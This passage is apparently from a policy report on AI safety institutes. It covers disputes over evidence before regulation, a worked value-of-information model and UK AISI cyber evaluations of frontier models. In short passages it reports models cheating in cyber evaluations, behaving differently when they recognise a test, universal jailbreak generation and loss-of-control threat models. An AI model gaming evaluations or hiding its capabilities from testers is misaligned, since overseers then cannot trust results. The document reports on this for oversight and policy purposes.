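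The comparison shows that such language is useful to people who want delay, but people who are honestly unsure about AI would say the same things. Tobacco is also an imperfect parallel because the US Surgeon General had concluded a year before that testimony that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. Evidence of that kind exists for AI scams and biased decisions, but not for a loss of human control.

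Casper and colleagues mention a closer parallel. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Research hastened action in that case because someone was funding the measurements and governments were willing to act on them.

They also question who is asking for more evidence. By their count, five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several start-ups. The signatories later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. These ties are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not refute it.

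Casper and colleagues are most persuasive on who controls the evidence. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a thorough search for hazards may create evidence that an opponent could use in court. If a company shares only some records with an institute that cannot demand the rest, officials see a small and flattering part of what the company knows.

Howell agrees with Casper and colleagues that AI companies know more than the people overseeing them. Howell concludes that governments should not write rules as if the risks were well understood, while Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should require companies to disclose more.

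### Whether a voluntary institute lends companies credibility

A company can reassure its customers somewhat by saying that government scientists tested its model, even if the public never sees the result. The Washington Examiner article, which favours voluntary testing, counts this as an advantage because the agreements provide "some confidence" that someone independent has checked companies' safety claims. Casper and colleagues consider voluntary openness potentially deceptive, because a company can reveal only what reflects well on it.

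Companies may influence the tests as well as the publicity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks the framework covers. Under the proposal, CAISI would develop them later with the companies it would measure. A letter published by the Federation of American Scientists asked senators to put the institute into law partly so that companies would "continue to have a voice" in setting standards. Winfree saw industry support of this kind as "classic regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the body that oversees them. He wanted Congress not to authorise the institute, while critics who want stricter rules usually want it to have more power.

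How much credibility an institute lends depends largely on whether it publishes bad news. Transformer reports that safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Customers can read about those weaknesses. But if an institute's reports stay secret, as CAISI's have since June, the public learns only that a test took place.

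### Study in place of rules

The strongest evidence for the action-first camp comes from proposals that would fund research while blocking laws. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) recommended to a House committee's working group that the country spend a period learning before regulating AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a draft a year later by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and allowed the federal government to override state AI laws for three years.

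The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress cancels state laws before a federal system is in place, there might be no working rules for a time. Congress can cancel those laws with a single sentence, but a federal system takes years to build.

Others think waiting is the mistake. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article, points out that insurance and the courts can compensate the victims when a chemical plant explodes, but nobody can compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. It concludes that governments need licensing, independent tests before release and the power to halt development. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and deal with competition and privacy.

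Casper and colleagues reply to the claim that gathering evidence amounts to doing nothing. They compare a law requiring nutrition labels with a ban on an ingredient. Under the label law, companies can still sell what they like, but buyers and regulators can see what is in the food. A law requiring developers to register their most powerful models would work similarly, and its worst likely effect would be some unnecessary paperwork. Courts could then compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up. Later rules would also be better because officials would know more.

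This succeeds as a defence of compulsory disclosure, but it does much less for a voluntary institute, which requires nothing of a company.

Casper and colleagues' survey found that South Korea and the European Union had both institutes and broad AI laws, so it is hard to claim that institutes generally replace rules. The survey cannot show whether Britain or Canada, which had institutes but no such laws, would have legislated sooner without the institutes.

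Those who want evidence first fear that giving governments more capacity will lead to too much regulation, and those who want action first fear that it will lead to too little. Obernolte and Trahan's draft gave each camp grounds for its fear. It would have authorised $100 million for CAISI and put CAISI in charge of licensing the organisations that audit AI models, while suspending state laws, according to Transformer. By November 2026 Trahan was rewriting a related bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

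## How likely the harm must be for the information to be worth its price

An AI safety institute is most useful to a government that thinks the grave dangers of AI are likely enough to investigate but not yet likely enough to act on. Critics who want evidence first put the probability below that range, and critics who want action first put it above. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate how wide the range is.

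### The value of knowing for certain

Suppose a government assigns a prior probability p to a particular danger from AI being real. If the danger is real and the government does nothing, the country loses an amount L. The government can prevent the whole loss by spending a smaller amount, C, beforehand.

Without more information, the government can do nothing, which costs pL on average, or act, which costs C whether or not the danger exists. It should choose the cheaper option, so its expected cost is min(pL, C), the smaller of the two. The two are equal when p = C/L, so the government should act if the probability is higher than that and do nothing if it is lower.

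Now suppose somebody could tell the minister for certain, before the decision, whether the danger was real. The government would then spend C only if it was, which has probability p, so the expected cost would fall to pC. The difference between the two expected costs is the most the government should pay to be told:

value of perfect information = min(pL, C) − pC

When p is below C/L, the information is worth p(L − C), because it could protect the country from a danger the government would otherwise have ignored. When p is above C/L, it is worth (1 − p)C, because it could save the government from paying for an unnecessary precaution. The value is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where there is nothing to learn, and greatest at p = C/L, where taking the precaution and going without it have the same expected cost.

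In an invented example, the loss would be £100 billion and preventing it would cost £2 billion, so the government should act if the probability of harm is above 2%. At exactly 2%, perfect information is worth £1.96 billion. An institute costs £100 million, about 18 months of the UK institute's current funding. If it could supply perfect information, it would repay its cost at any probability from about 0.1% to 95%.

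That range helps to explain the appeal of the capacity argument, since a minister should fund an institute whether they think the danger is almost certainly imaginary or very probably real. But no institute's information is perfect.

### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the institute's test catches 60% of real dangers and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. These figures are also invented.

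Suppose 1,000 governments each put the danger at 1%, and it is real for 10 of them. The test detects it for six of the ten and raises false alarms for 99 of the other 990. If every government with a positive result acts, 105 spend £2 billion each and the four it missed suffer the full loss, for a total of £610 billion. Without the test, none would act, because 1% is below the 2% threshold, and the ten would lose £1,000 billion in total. The test therefore saves £390 billion, or £390 million per government, almost four times its price.

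In general, a government that acts only on a positive result has an expected cost, in billions of pounds, of

2 × [0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 100 × 0.4p = 0.2 + 41p

The first part is the cost of responding to alarms, true and false, and the second is the harm from the dangers the test misses. Subtracting their sum from min(100p, 2) gives the value of the test. If the difference is negative, the test is worth zero, because the government can ignore its result.

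| Probability that the danger is real | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £98 million | Nothing |
| 0.5% | £490 million | £95 million |
| 1% | £980 million | £390 million |
| 2% | £1,960 million | £980 million |
| 4% | £1,920 million | £160 million |
| 10% | £1,800 million | Nothing |
| 50% | £1,000 million | Nothing |

This test repays £100 million only if p is between about 0.5% and 4.1%.

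A sceptical minister might put the probability of the danger at 0.1%. If 1,000 governments faced that probability, on average one would face a real danger and almost 100 would get false alarms. A positive result would therefore raise the probability to only 0.6%, well below the 2% at which acting makes sense. The minister should not act whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing, even if it is free.

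For a worried minister who starts at 10%, a clean result lowers the probability to 4.7%, which is still enough to justify spending the £2 billion. This minister should act without waiting for the test.

Testing is worth more to the sceptic if the institute can run a second, different test. Two positive results would raise the sceptic's probability of harm from 0.1% to about 3.5%, which is enough to act on. But the second test's errors must be independent of the first's, which is unlikely if the same team designed both. Even with independent errors, the two tests together would be worth only about £15 million to the sceptic.

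Better tests help the two ministers differently. If the institute cut its false alarms from 10% to 1%, the test would be worth its price once the probability of harm reached about 0.2%, instead of 0.5%, though the top of the range would hardly move. If it caught 90% of real dangers instead of 60%, the top would rise from 4.1% to almost 15%. An institute that wants to be useful to sceptics should therefore work hardest on avoiding false alarms.

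### How the stakes change the range

Supporters of the institutes often stress how bad a catastrophe would be. A larger potential loss lowers the probability of harm needed to justify a test, but it also lowers the probability at which a government should stop testing and act. If the loss were £1 trillion and everything else stayed the same, the imperfect test would be worth funding when the probability of harm was between about 0.05% and 0.4%. A minister who put that probability at 1% would have good reason to fund the test if the loss were £100 billion, but should pay for the precaution straight away if it were £1 trillion.

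A more expensive response has the reverse effect. Suppose the only way to prevent the £100 billion loss were a licensing system that cost the economy £20 billion. The test would then be worth its price if the probability of harm were between about 4% and 36%. So people who think strict regulation is very costly have more reason to want a test before the government regulates, provided they also think the danger is reasonably likely.

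The formula also means that the information can never be worth more than C. If the best response to a danger costs £50 million, even a perfect test is worth less than £50 million, because the government could pay for the response without testing. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should take cheap precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, without waiting to learn exactly what a model can do. It also means that a £100 million institute needs to inform at least one expensive decision or many cheap ones to justify its cost.

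The calculation so far assumes that ministers always act on the test result. If they ignored it half the time, the test's value would halve, and it would be worth its price only if the probability of harm were between about 0.7% and 3.9%.

The calculation also assumes that the government is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing £100 billion as no worse than losing £1 billion for certain. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that when a decision-maker's attitude to risk matters, the information's value can still be defined as its buying price, the most the decision-maker should pay for it. Most governments would probably pay extra to avoid a disaster. This has the same effect as a larger L, making both testing and immediate action attractive at lower probabilities.

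### Good, Howard and Askell

The mathematician I.J. Good, whom Michelle Donelan quoted on science fiction when she introduced the UK institute, also wrote a proof relevant to funding it. His *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) showed that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). The reason is the same as for the forest planner, who could always ignore what the scientists found.

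Janina Hosiasson made a similar argument before Good, in 1931, and Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved the result in a note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, the kind an AI evaluation usually produces.

The proof assumes that evidence is free, in delay and danger as well as money, and an AI safety institute's evidence may not be. If a team writes down how to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, and the notes leak, the test has added to the danger it was measuring. According to the philosopher Gregory Wheeler, the usual defence of the principle is that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. But *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and disputes the proof's assumptions.

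Decision-makers also have to interpret the evidence correctly. If the worried minister who starts at 10% treats a clean result as proof of safety and cancels the precaution, the expected cost is £4.3 billion, mostly from dangers the test misses. Acting without a test would have cost £2 billion. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and responds to every alarm does about £140 million worse than one who never tests. Institutes can therefore do harm with accurate information if they don't explain how often their tests are wrong, so the UK institute has good reason to insist that its results are not safety certificates.

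In 1966 Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed how to put a price on information. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measured information by how improbable a message was, so two equally unlikely messages counted the same, even if one was about a bankruptcy and the other about a meal. In *Information Value Theory*, Howard argued that a decision-maker must also consider the consequences. He worked out what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its own costs, or its competitors' lowest bid, before making an offer. The formula at the start of this section is a very simple case of his method.

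Supporters of charity have made the most direct use of these ideas in arguing for unproven projects. In the talk *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell (2017) compared two coins, one never tossed and the other tossed a million times, with about half the tosses landing heads. A sensible person would put the chance of heads at 50% for either coin, but five heads in a row would change the estimate for the untested coin and make almost no difference to the other. Askell calls the estimate for the untested coin less "resilient" and argues that information is usually worth more where beliefs are less resilient.

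Askell's main example is a drug that costs $100 per patient. Doctors think it equally likely to add two years of life or ten, an average of six, while the established drugs add five on average. A $5,000 trial would settle the question. If the new drug proved poor, doctors would return to the old ones, so after a trial patients would gain an average of 7.5 years instead of six. Askell says the trial is the better use of the money if there are more than 2,000 patients. But her figures imply that about 200 would be enough, since $5,000 would otherwise treat 50 people and add 300 years of life, while the trial adds 1.5 years for each later patient.

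Askell (2019), in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, concluded that donors choosing between two projects with the same expected benefit should generally prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because they would learn more from it. By this argument, the lack of evidence usually raised as an objection to AI safety institutes is a reason to fund them. But the argument assumes equal expected benefits, and Askell acknowledged that someone with a sceptical prior might need substantial positive evidence before expecting any project to do much better than nothing. A minister who thinks that most predicted technological disasters never happen has such a prior.

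Doctors can use the result of Askell's drug trial for every later patient, because the drug does not change, whereas a finding about an AI model goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

She also thought exploring was worthwhile only if it was inexpensive and the delay would do little harm. Nobody should stop to gather information "when cars are driving towards you". People who want governments to act before gathering more information think governments are in that situation.

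### How health economists use the same method

Health services often decide whether to pay for a treatment or for more research on it. In *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) set out good practice for these calculations on behalf of an international society of health economists. The formula above gives what they call the "expected value of perfect information". The "expected value of sample information" is what a particular imperfect study would be worth. Subtracting the study's cost gives its net benefit, which for the imperfect AI test at p = 2% is £980 million minus £100 million, or £880 million.

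Health economists also calculate the value of settling only part of the question. This matters for AI because most institutes test what a model can do, and a dangerous ability is only one of the conditions for harm. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can help someone make a weapon and, if it can, a 5% chance that somebody will succeed in using it. The overall probability is then 1%. If a perfect test showed that the model could help, the probability would rise to 5% and the government would act. Knowing whether the model can help would be worth £600 million.

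Another minister might also arrive at 1%, but by thinking it 80% likely that the model can help and only 1.25% likely that anyone would then succeed. To this minister a perfect test of the model would be worth nothing, because even the worst result would raise the probability only to 1.25%, below the threshold of 2%. The government would do better to study potential attackers. So testing is worth funding only if the total probability is within the right range and the uncertainty is about something the institute can measure.

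In health, officials can use such findings to give partial approval, called "only in research", in which the health service pays for a new treatment only for patients who take part in a study of it. Fenwick and colleagues recommend considering this when adopting the treatment would require spending that could not be recovered, such as on a new building. Patients outside the study may miss a treatment that works, and the analysts count this loss against the research. Users would lose out in a similar way if officials delayed an AI model to test it. Fenwick and colleagues also conclude that a developer should stop developing a treatment if it is not worth its price on current evidence and further research is not worthwhile either.

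Even in health, Fenwick and colleagues write, the method's use in real decisions "remains limited", partly because people find it complex and hard to interpret. Drug trials at least give health analysts a starting estimate of how well a drug works. AI analysts would have to invent most of their figures, as this section has done, and could easily mistake precise results for accurate ones.

### What the Treasury asks for

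British officials who propose new spending have to follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to judging whether a proposal is good value. It does not require proof that a danger exists. It allows for appraisals that may be uncertain for lack of evidence, and recommends research and pilot studies to reduce that uncertainty. It also says officials should give proportionate attention to "tail risks", rare events with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. The usual summary figures can hide such events, because officials often report a cost that only one project in ten would exceed, and for a disaster with a 1% chance that figure would be zero.

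Other Treasury rules make an institute harder to justify. Officials must lower their estimates of benefits, because benefits usually turn out smaller than sponsors expected. They must also discount later benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. At that rate, a £100 billion loss ten years away counts as about £71 billion today, and the imperfect test would be worth its price if the probability of harm were between about 0.7% and 5.8%. The Treasury's rate for effects on life and health is 1.5%, so the adjustment would be smaller if most of the loss were deaths.

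The Treasury recommends real options analysis, which counts the value of being able to choose later, for projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse. But it warns that estimating the probabilities can introduce "spurious accuracy".

### What the same money would buy elsewhere

A £100 million test that returns slightly more than it costs is not obviously a good use of the money, which might do more elsewhere. Spending on the National Health Service is a convenient comparison.

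Officials measure gains in health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health. In 2026 NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth paying for, raised its standard limit for new medicines to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. At those prices, £100 million buys roughly 2,900 to 4,000 QALYs.

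To compare those years with a loss avoided, a minister needs to value them in money. The Treasury has used £70,000 per QALY, in 2020–21 prices. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025) reports that the health department used this figure to value the health benefits of a higher legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million. At that value per QALY, £100 million spent on medicines at NICE's limits produces health worth £200 million to £280 million. If the institute has to match the upper figure, the imperfect test is worthwhile only if p is between about 0.8% and 3.7%.

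Medicines at NICE's limit are among the more expensive ways to improve health. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports an estimate that each extra £10 million for the health service in 2008–09 produced 773 QALYs, or one for every £12,936. The health department rounds this to £15,000 in its assessments. The ABPI's *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population* puts the figure at £19,085 in current prices, though the ABPI represents drug companies, which benefit if the government accepts a higher figure. At £19,085, £100 million would buy about 5,200 QALYs, worth roughly £370 million. The institute would then have to meet a stricter test, and p would have to be between about 1% and 3.5%.

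Comparing testing with proven spending, rather than only with its own cost, roughly doubles the probability of harm at which testing is worth funding, from 0.5% to 1%. A 1% chance is still far from proof that the danger is real. But a minister who put the chance at 0.5% would now reject the institute, and might have approved it if it only had to repay its own cost.

These results depend on the £100 billion loss. At £70,000 per QALY, that equals about 1.4 million years of healthy life, or the deaths of some 36,000 people with 40 healthy years left each. A less harmful danger would have to be more likely to justify the spending, and someone who fears human extinction would consider £100 billion far too low.

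### Benefits that do not depend on grave risk

Even if p is zero, an institute may offset some of its cost by improving procurement, technical standards and cyber defence. If these benefits exceeded £100 million, the institute would be worth funding whatever the probability of catastrophe.

The formula can undervalue what the institutes would learn about cyber defence. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so the probability that the danger is real is 100%, and the formula gives no value to learning about it. But officials are still unsure which weaknesses AI will help attackers find and which defences to buy first. Answers to those questions can be valuable if they change what somebody repairs.

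A careful minister would count only the benefits that a cheaper body could not provide. Suppose a £20 million team in a standards agency could deliver every ordinary benefit the institute offers. The institute's remaining £80 million would then have to pay for itself through tests for grave dangers, which would be worth funding if the probability of danger were at least about 0.47%, instead of 0.51%. The threshold falls only slightly because, at low probabilities, the main obstacle is the expected cost of responding to false alarms. With a 10% false alarm rate and a £2 billion response, that cost is about £200 million. A minister who put the probability of danger below about 0.34% would gain nothing from the test even if it were free.

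### When nobody can defend a probability

This calculation assumes that a minister has a value for p. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of catastrophe from AI have no sound basis. If they are right, the calculation is unsound too, because it starts from such a forecast.

HM Treasury requires officials to calculate "switching values" for the option they prefer. A switching value is the point an uncertain figure would have to reach for the option to stop being good value. *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* works through an imaginary project with a starting cost of £2 million. Its benefits exceed its costs until the starting cost reaches £2,582,000, so officials who are unsure of the true cost need only decide whether it is likely to go that high.

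For the imperfect test in this section, the switching values of p are about 0.5% and 4.1%. Ministers need only agree that p probably lies between these values, not on an exact number. That is easier, but the Treasury expects officials to use past evidence to judge whether a switching value is likely, and there is no such evidence for an AI catastrophe.

Averaging expert opinions helps only so much, because the best policy can depend on how they are combined. Suppose one adviser puts the danger at 0.1% and another at 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, at which the government should act without testing. Averaging the estimates by order of magnitude gives 1%, at which the test is worth nearly four times its price. The sceptic's estimate alone would lead the minister to do nothing. Mathematics alone cannot determine which method to use.

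A government could try to do without probabilities. The Treasury does this for climate change. It says nobody can assign probabilities to its scenarios, and asks officials to check long-lived projects against warming of 2°C and of 4°C. The equivalent for AI would be to compare what each policy costs if the danger is real and if it is not. The figures for the test are averages that allow for its mistakes and include the £100 million fee.

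| Policy | Cost if the danger is not real | Cost if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | £100 billion |
| Act without testing | £2 billion | £2 billion |
| Test, and act on a positive result | £0.3 billion | £41.3 billion |

A cautious government might choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, which is to act without testing. If it instead chose the policy it would least regret after learning the truth, it would still act without testing unless the test caught more than about 98% of real dangers. A government that refuses to spend money on any danger without proof would do nothing. Below that accuracy, none of these rules recommends the institute. Testing is the best of the three policies only if a government judges that the danger is neither very unlikely nor very likely, which requires at least a rough estimate of p.

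The Treasury allows another approach, which it uses mainly for defence. Because officials often cannot put a price on national security, they usually take the objective as given and look for the cheapest way to achieve it. Ministers could decide, without stating a probability, that the country must be able to tell whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and then ask officials to find the cheapest way to do that. But this method cannot show that the objective is worth having, and opponents of the institutes mostly dispute the objective.

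## What government tests can and cannot show

The hypothetical test in the previous section caught 60% of real dangers and raised a false alarm 10% of the time. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for a real AI safety institute's tests. To measure them, researchers would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and no such collection exists, so a minister has to judge the tests by how the institute ran them.

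When the UK government founded its AI safety institute, it warned that evaluations might not find the full extent of what a system can do or prove that its safeguards work. It also thought there might be fundamental limits to how well any evaluation can assess risk.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

If a model breaks into a simulated network, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the time, tools and instructions they gave it.

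In the spring of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on computers that run industrial machinery. The model got stuck in a part of the exercise that involved ordinary office computing and did not finish, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautioned that it might still be good at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

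The result also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and testers usually cap the number of tokens per attempt. AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. An attacker with a bigger budget might get further than the testers did.

Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests) for even the best-defended systems. A year earlier, a tester who had failed to break one of those systems could have truthfully reported that its safeguards held.

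When a test of a model's capabilities finds nothing worrying, it should therefore reassure ministers less than a worrying result should alarm them. This difference matters most to a minister who already thinks the danger is fairly likely.

### What the four test areas take for granted

The founding paper listed four areas for the institute's early tests. Each area contains a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause harm and by what steps.

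| Test area | Who or what would cause the harm | What the area assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities (abilities useful for both good and harm) | A criminal or terrorist | Lack of skill holds attackers back, and a model could supply it |
| Societal impacts | Ordinary use by large numbers of people | Harms such as bias and manipulation will grow as AI spreads |
| System safety and security | Someone who breaks a model's safeguards or steals it | The model can do something dangerous enough to protect |
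| Loss of control | The AI system itself | Abilities such as deception could appear unexpectedly and weaken human oversight |

People dispute all of these assumptions to some degree. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think a terrorist's main obstacle may be getting materials and equipment. If they are right, testing whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen measures something less important than it seems.

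The government also made a judgement in choosing what to leave out. In her foreword to the same paper, Donelan worried that AI could transform labour markets and concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, but neither concern became one of the four areas. By November 2026 the priorities had shifted further. Of the seven example research areas the AI Security Institute gave that month, three (alignment, control and autonomy) were about whether AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control, and none was about bias.

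To choose its tests, an institute needs a view about which risks are plausible, but that view can be modest. A minister who thinks loss of control is merely possible has a reason to look for early signs of it, while one who thinks the idea is incoherent would spend the money on something else.

None of the four areas covers how well prepared the rest of society is. Hogarth acknowledged in 2024 that many risks would come from how people deployed a model rather than from the model itself. A test can show that a model finds a certain weakness in hospital software, but not how many hospitals have already fixed it.

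### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's most informative results come from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

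In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May the newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower strengthens that evidence.

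The exact success rate matters less to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 83%. But on a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders. The Last Ones had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. For a large set of smaller cyber tasks, its staff timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the others. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, this was 16 minutes.

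In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by almost three and the faster rate by almost six, so a department planning a year ahead would have received very different advice within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it could not yet tell whether these results marked a new trend.

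The direction of the trend is better established than its speed. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from results by METR, an American non-profit that tests models on software tasks. This supports the estimate because METR uses different tasks.

### The hardest test so far

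On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, helped review its security.

AISI had planted weaknesses in earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, whose defences included software that detects attacks on individual computers. The testers told the models only to take control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

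Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short another. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Given 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under those conditions is unlikely to be below about 78%.

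The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network it defeated had taken AISI five months to design and build.

AISI says people should read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or larger budgets might have made the models more successful. That is a reasonable way to describe the models' skill, but the results are not a floor on what the models could do to a real company, because some of the test conditions made the attack easier. An error in the network's router gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and the testers had switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. No security team was watching, and the models' own safeguards were off.

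AISI's tests thus tend to understate what a model can do and overstate what it could do to a well-defended target, and a minister who accounts for only one of these errors will misread the results.

### When models pass every test

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test the institute built. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), models solved it the first time AISI used it. This surprised the institute's own specialists, even though the government founded the institute to minimise surprise. But they learned that their forecast was wrong because they had built the test, which a panel of experts without a laboratory could not have done.

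AISI's smaller cyber tasks had already become too easy. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says that without the cap, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

METR's tests have reached the same limit. Its main measure is how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In May 2026, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

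A test that every model passes can show that models have crossed a threshold, but not whether the next model is slightly better or several times better. A minister would need to know that to decide how quickly to prepare. If an institute stops building harder tests, it will soon be able to report only that the latest model did well.

High scores can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that the company was worried about contamination, which usually means that a model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a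 test, and AISI found that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments could work out the institute's name.

### From a simulated network to a real one

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said it also provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

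A test on real products gives some support to his caution. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, asks them to attack real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the highest level.

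According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some sceptics also observed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because an increase there would show up as more incidents rather than one disaster.

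The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims being more willing to blame AI, particularly after the agency published guidance on such attacks that month.

These attacks did not look much like Zero Energy. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's finding that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that AI tools gave them no abilities ordinary criminals lacked. The tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. This fits the judgement in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed and scale.

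AISI measured what the Astra models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker, the question its founders had put first among their test areas. The results are relevant because a model that can work unaided for 15 hours lets one criminal attack many targets at once, but they do not show how many criminals will do so or how many will succeed.

These results should change a minister's views on cyber defence considerably. The tests and the reported attacks are different kinds of evidence, and both indicate that AI is making attacks cheaper. That is enough to justify fixing old weaknesses sooner, which is cheap and worth doing even if the tests exaggerate the effect. The results provide much less support for a forecast of how many organisations will suffer a serious breach, or for an expensive restriction whose benefit depends on that number.

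### What novices did in a laboratory

Biological attacks are rare, so researchers have few real cases to compare with test results and have to run experiments with human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and co-authors published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial with 153 novices. The researchers gave some of them AI models and the others only the internet, then asked them all to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material.

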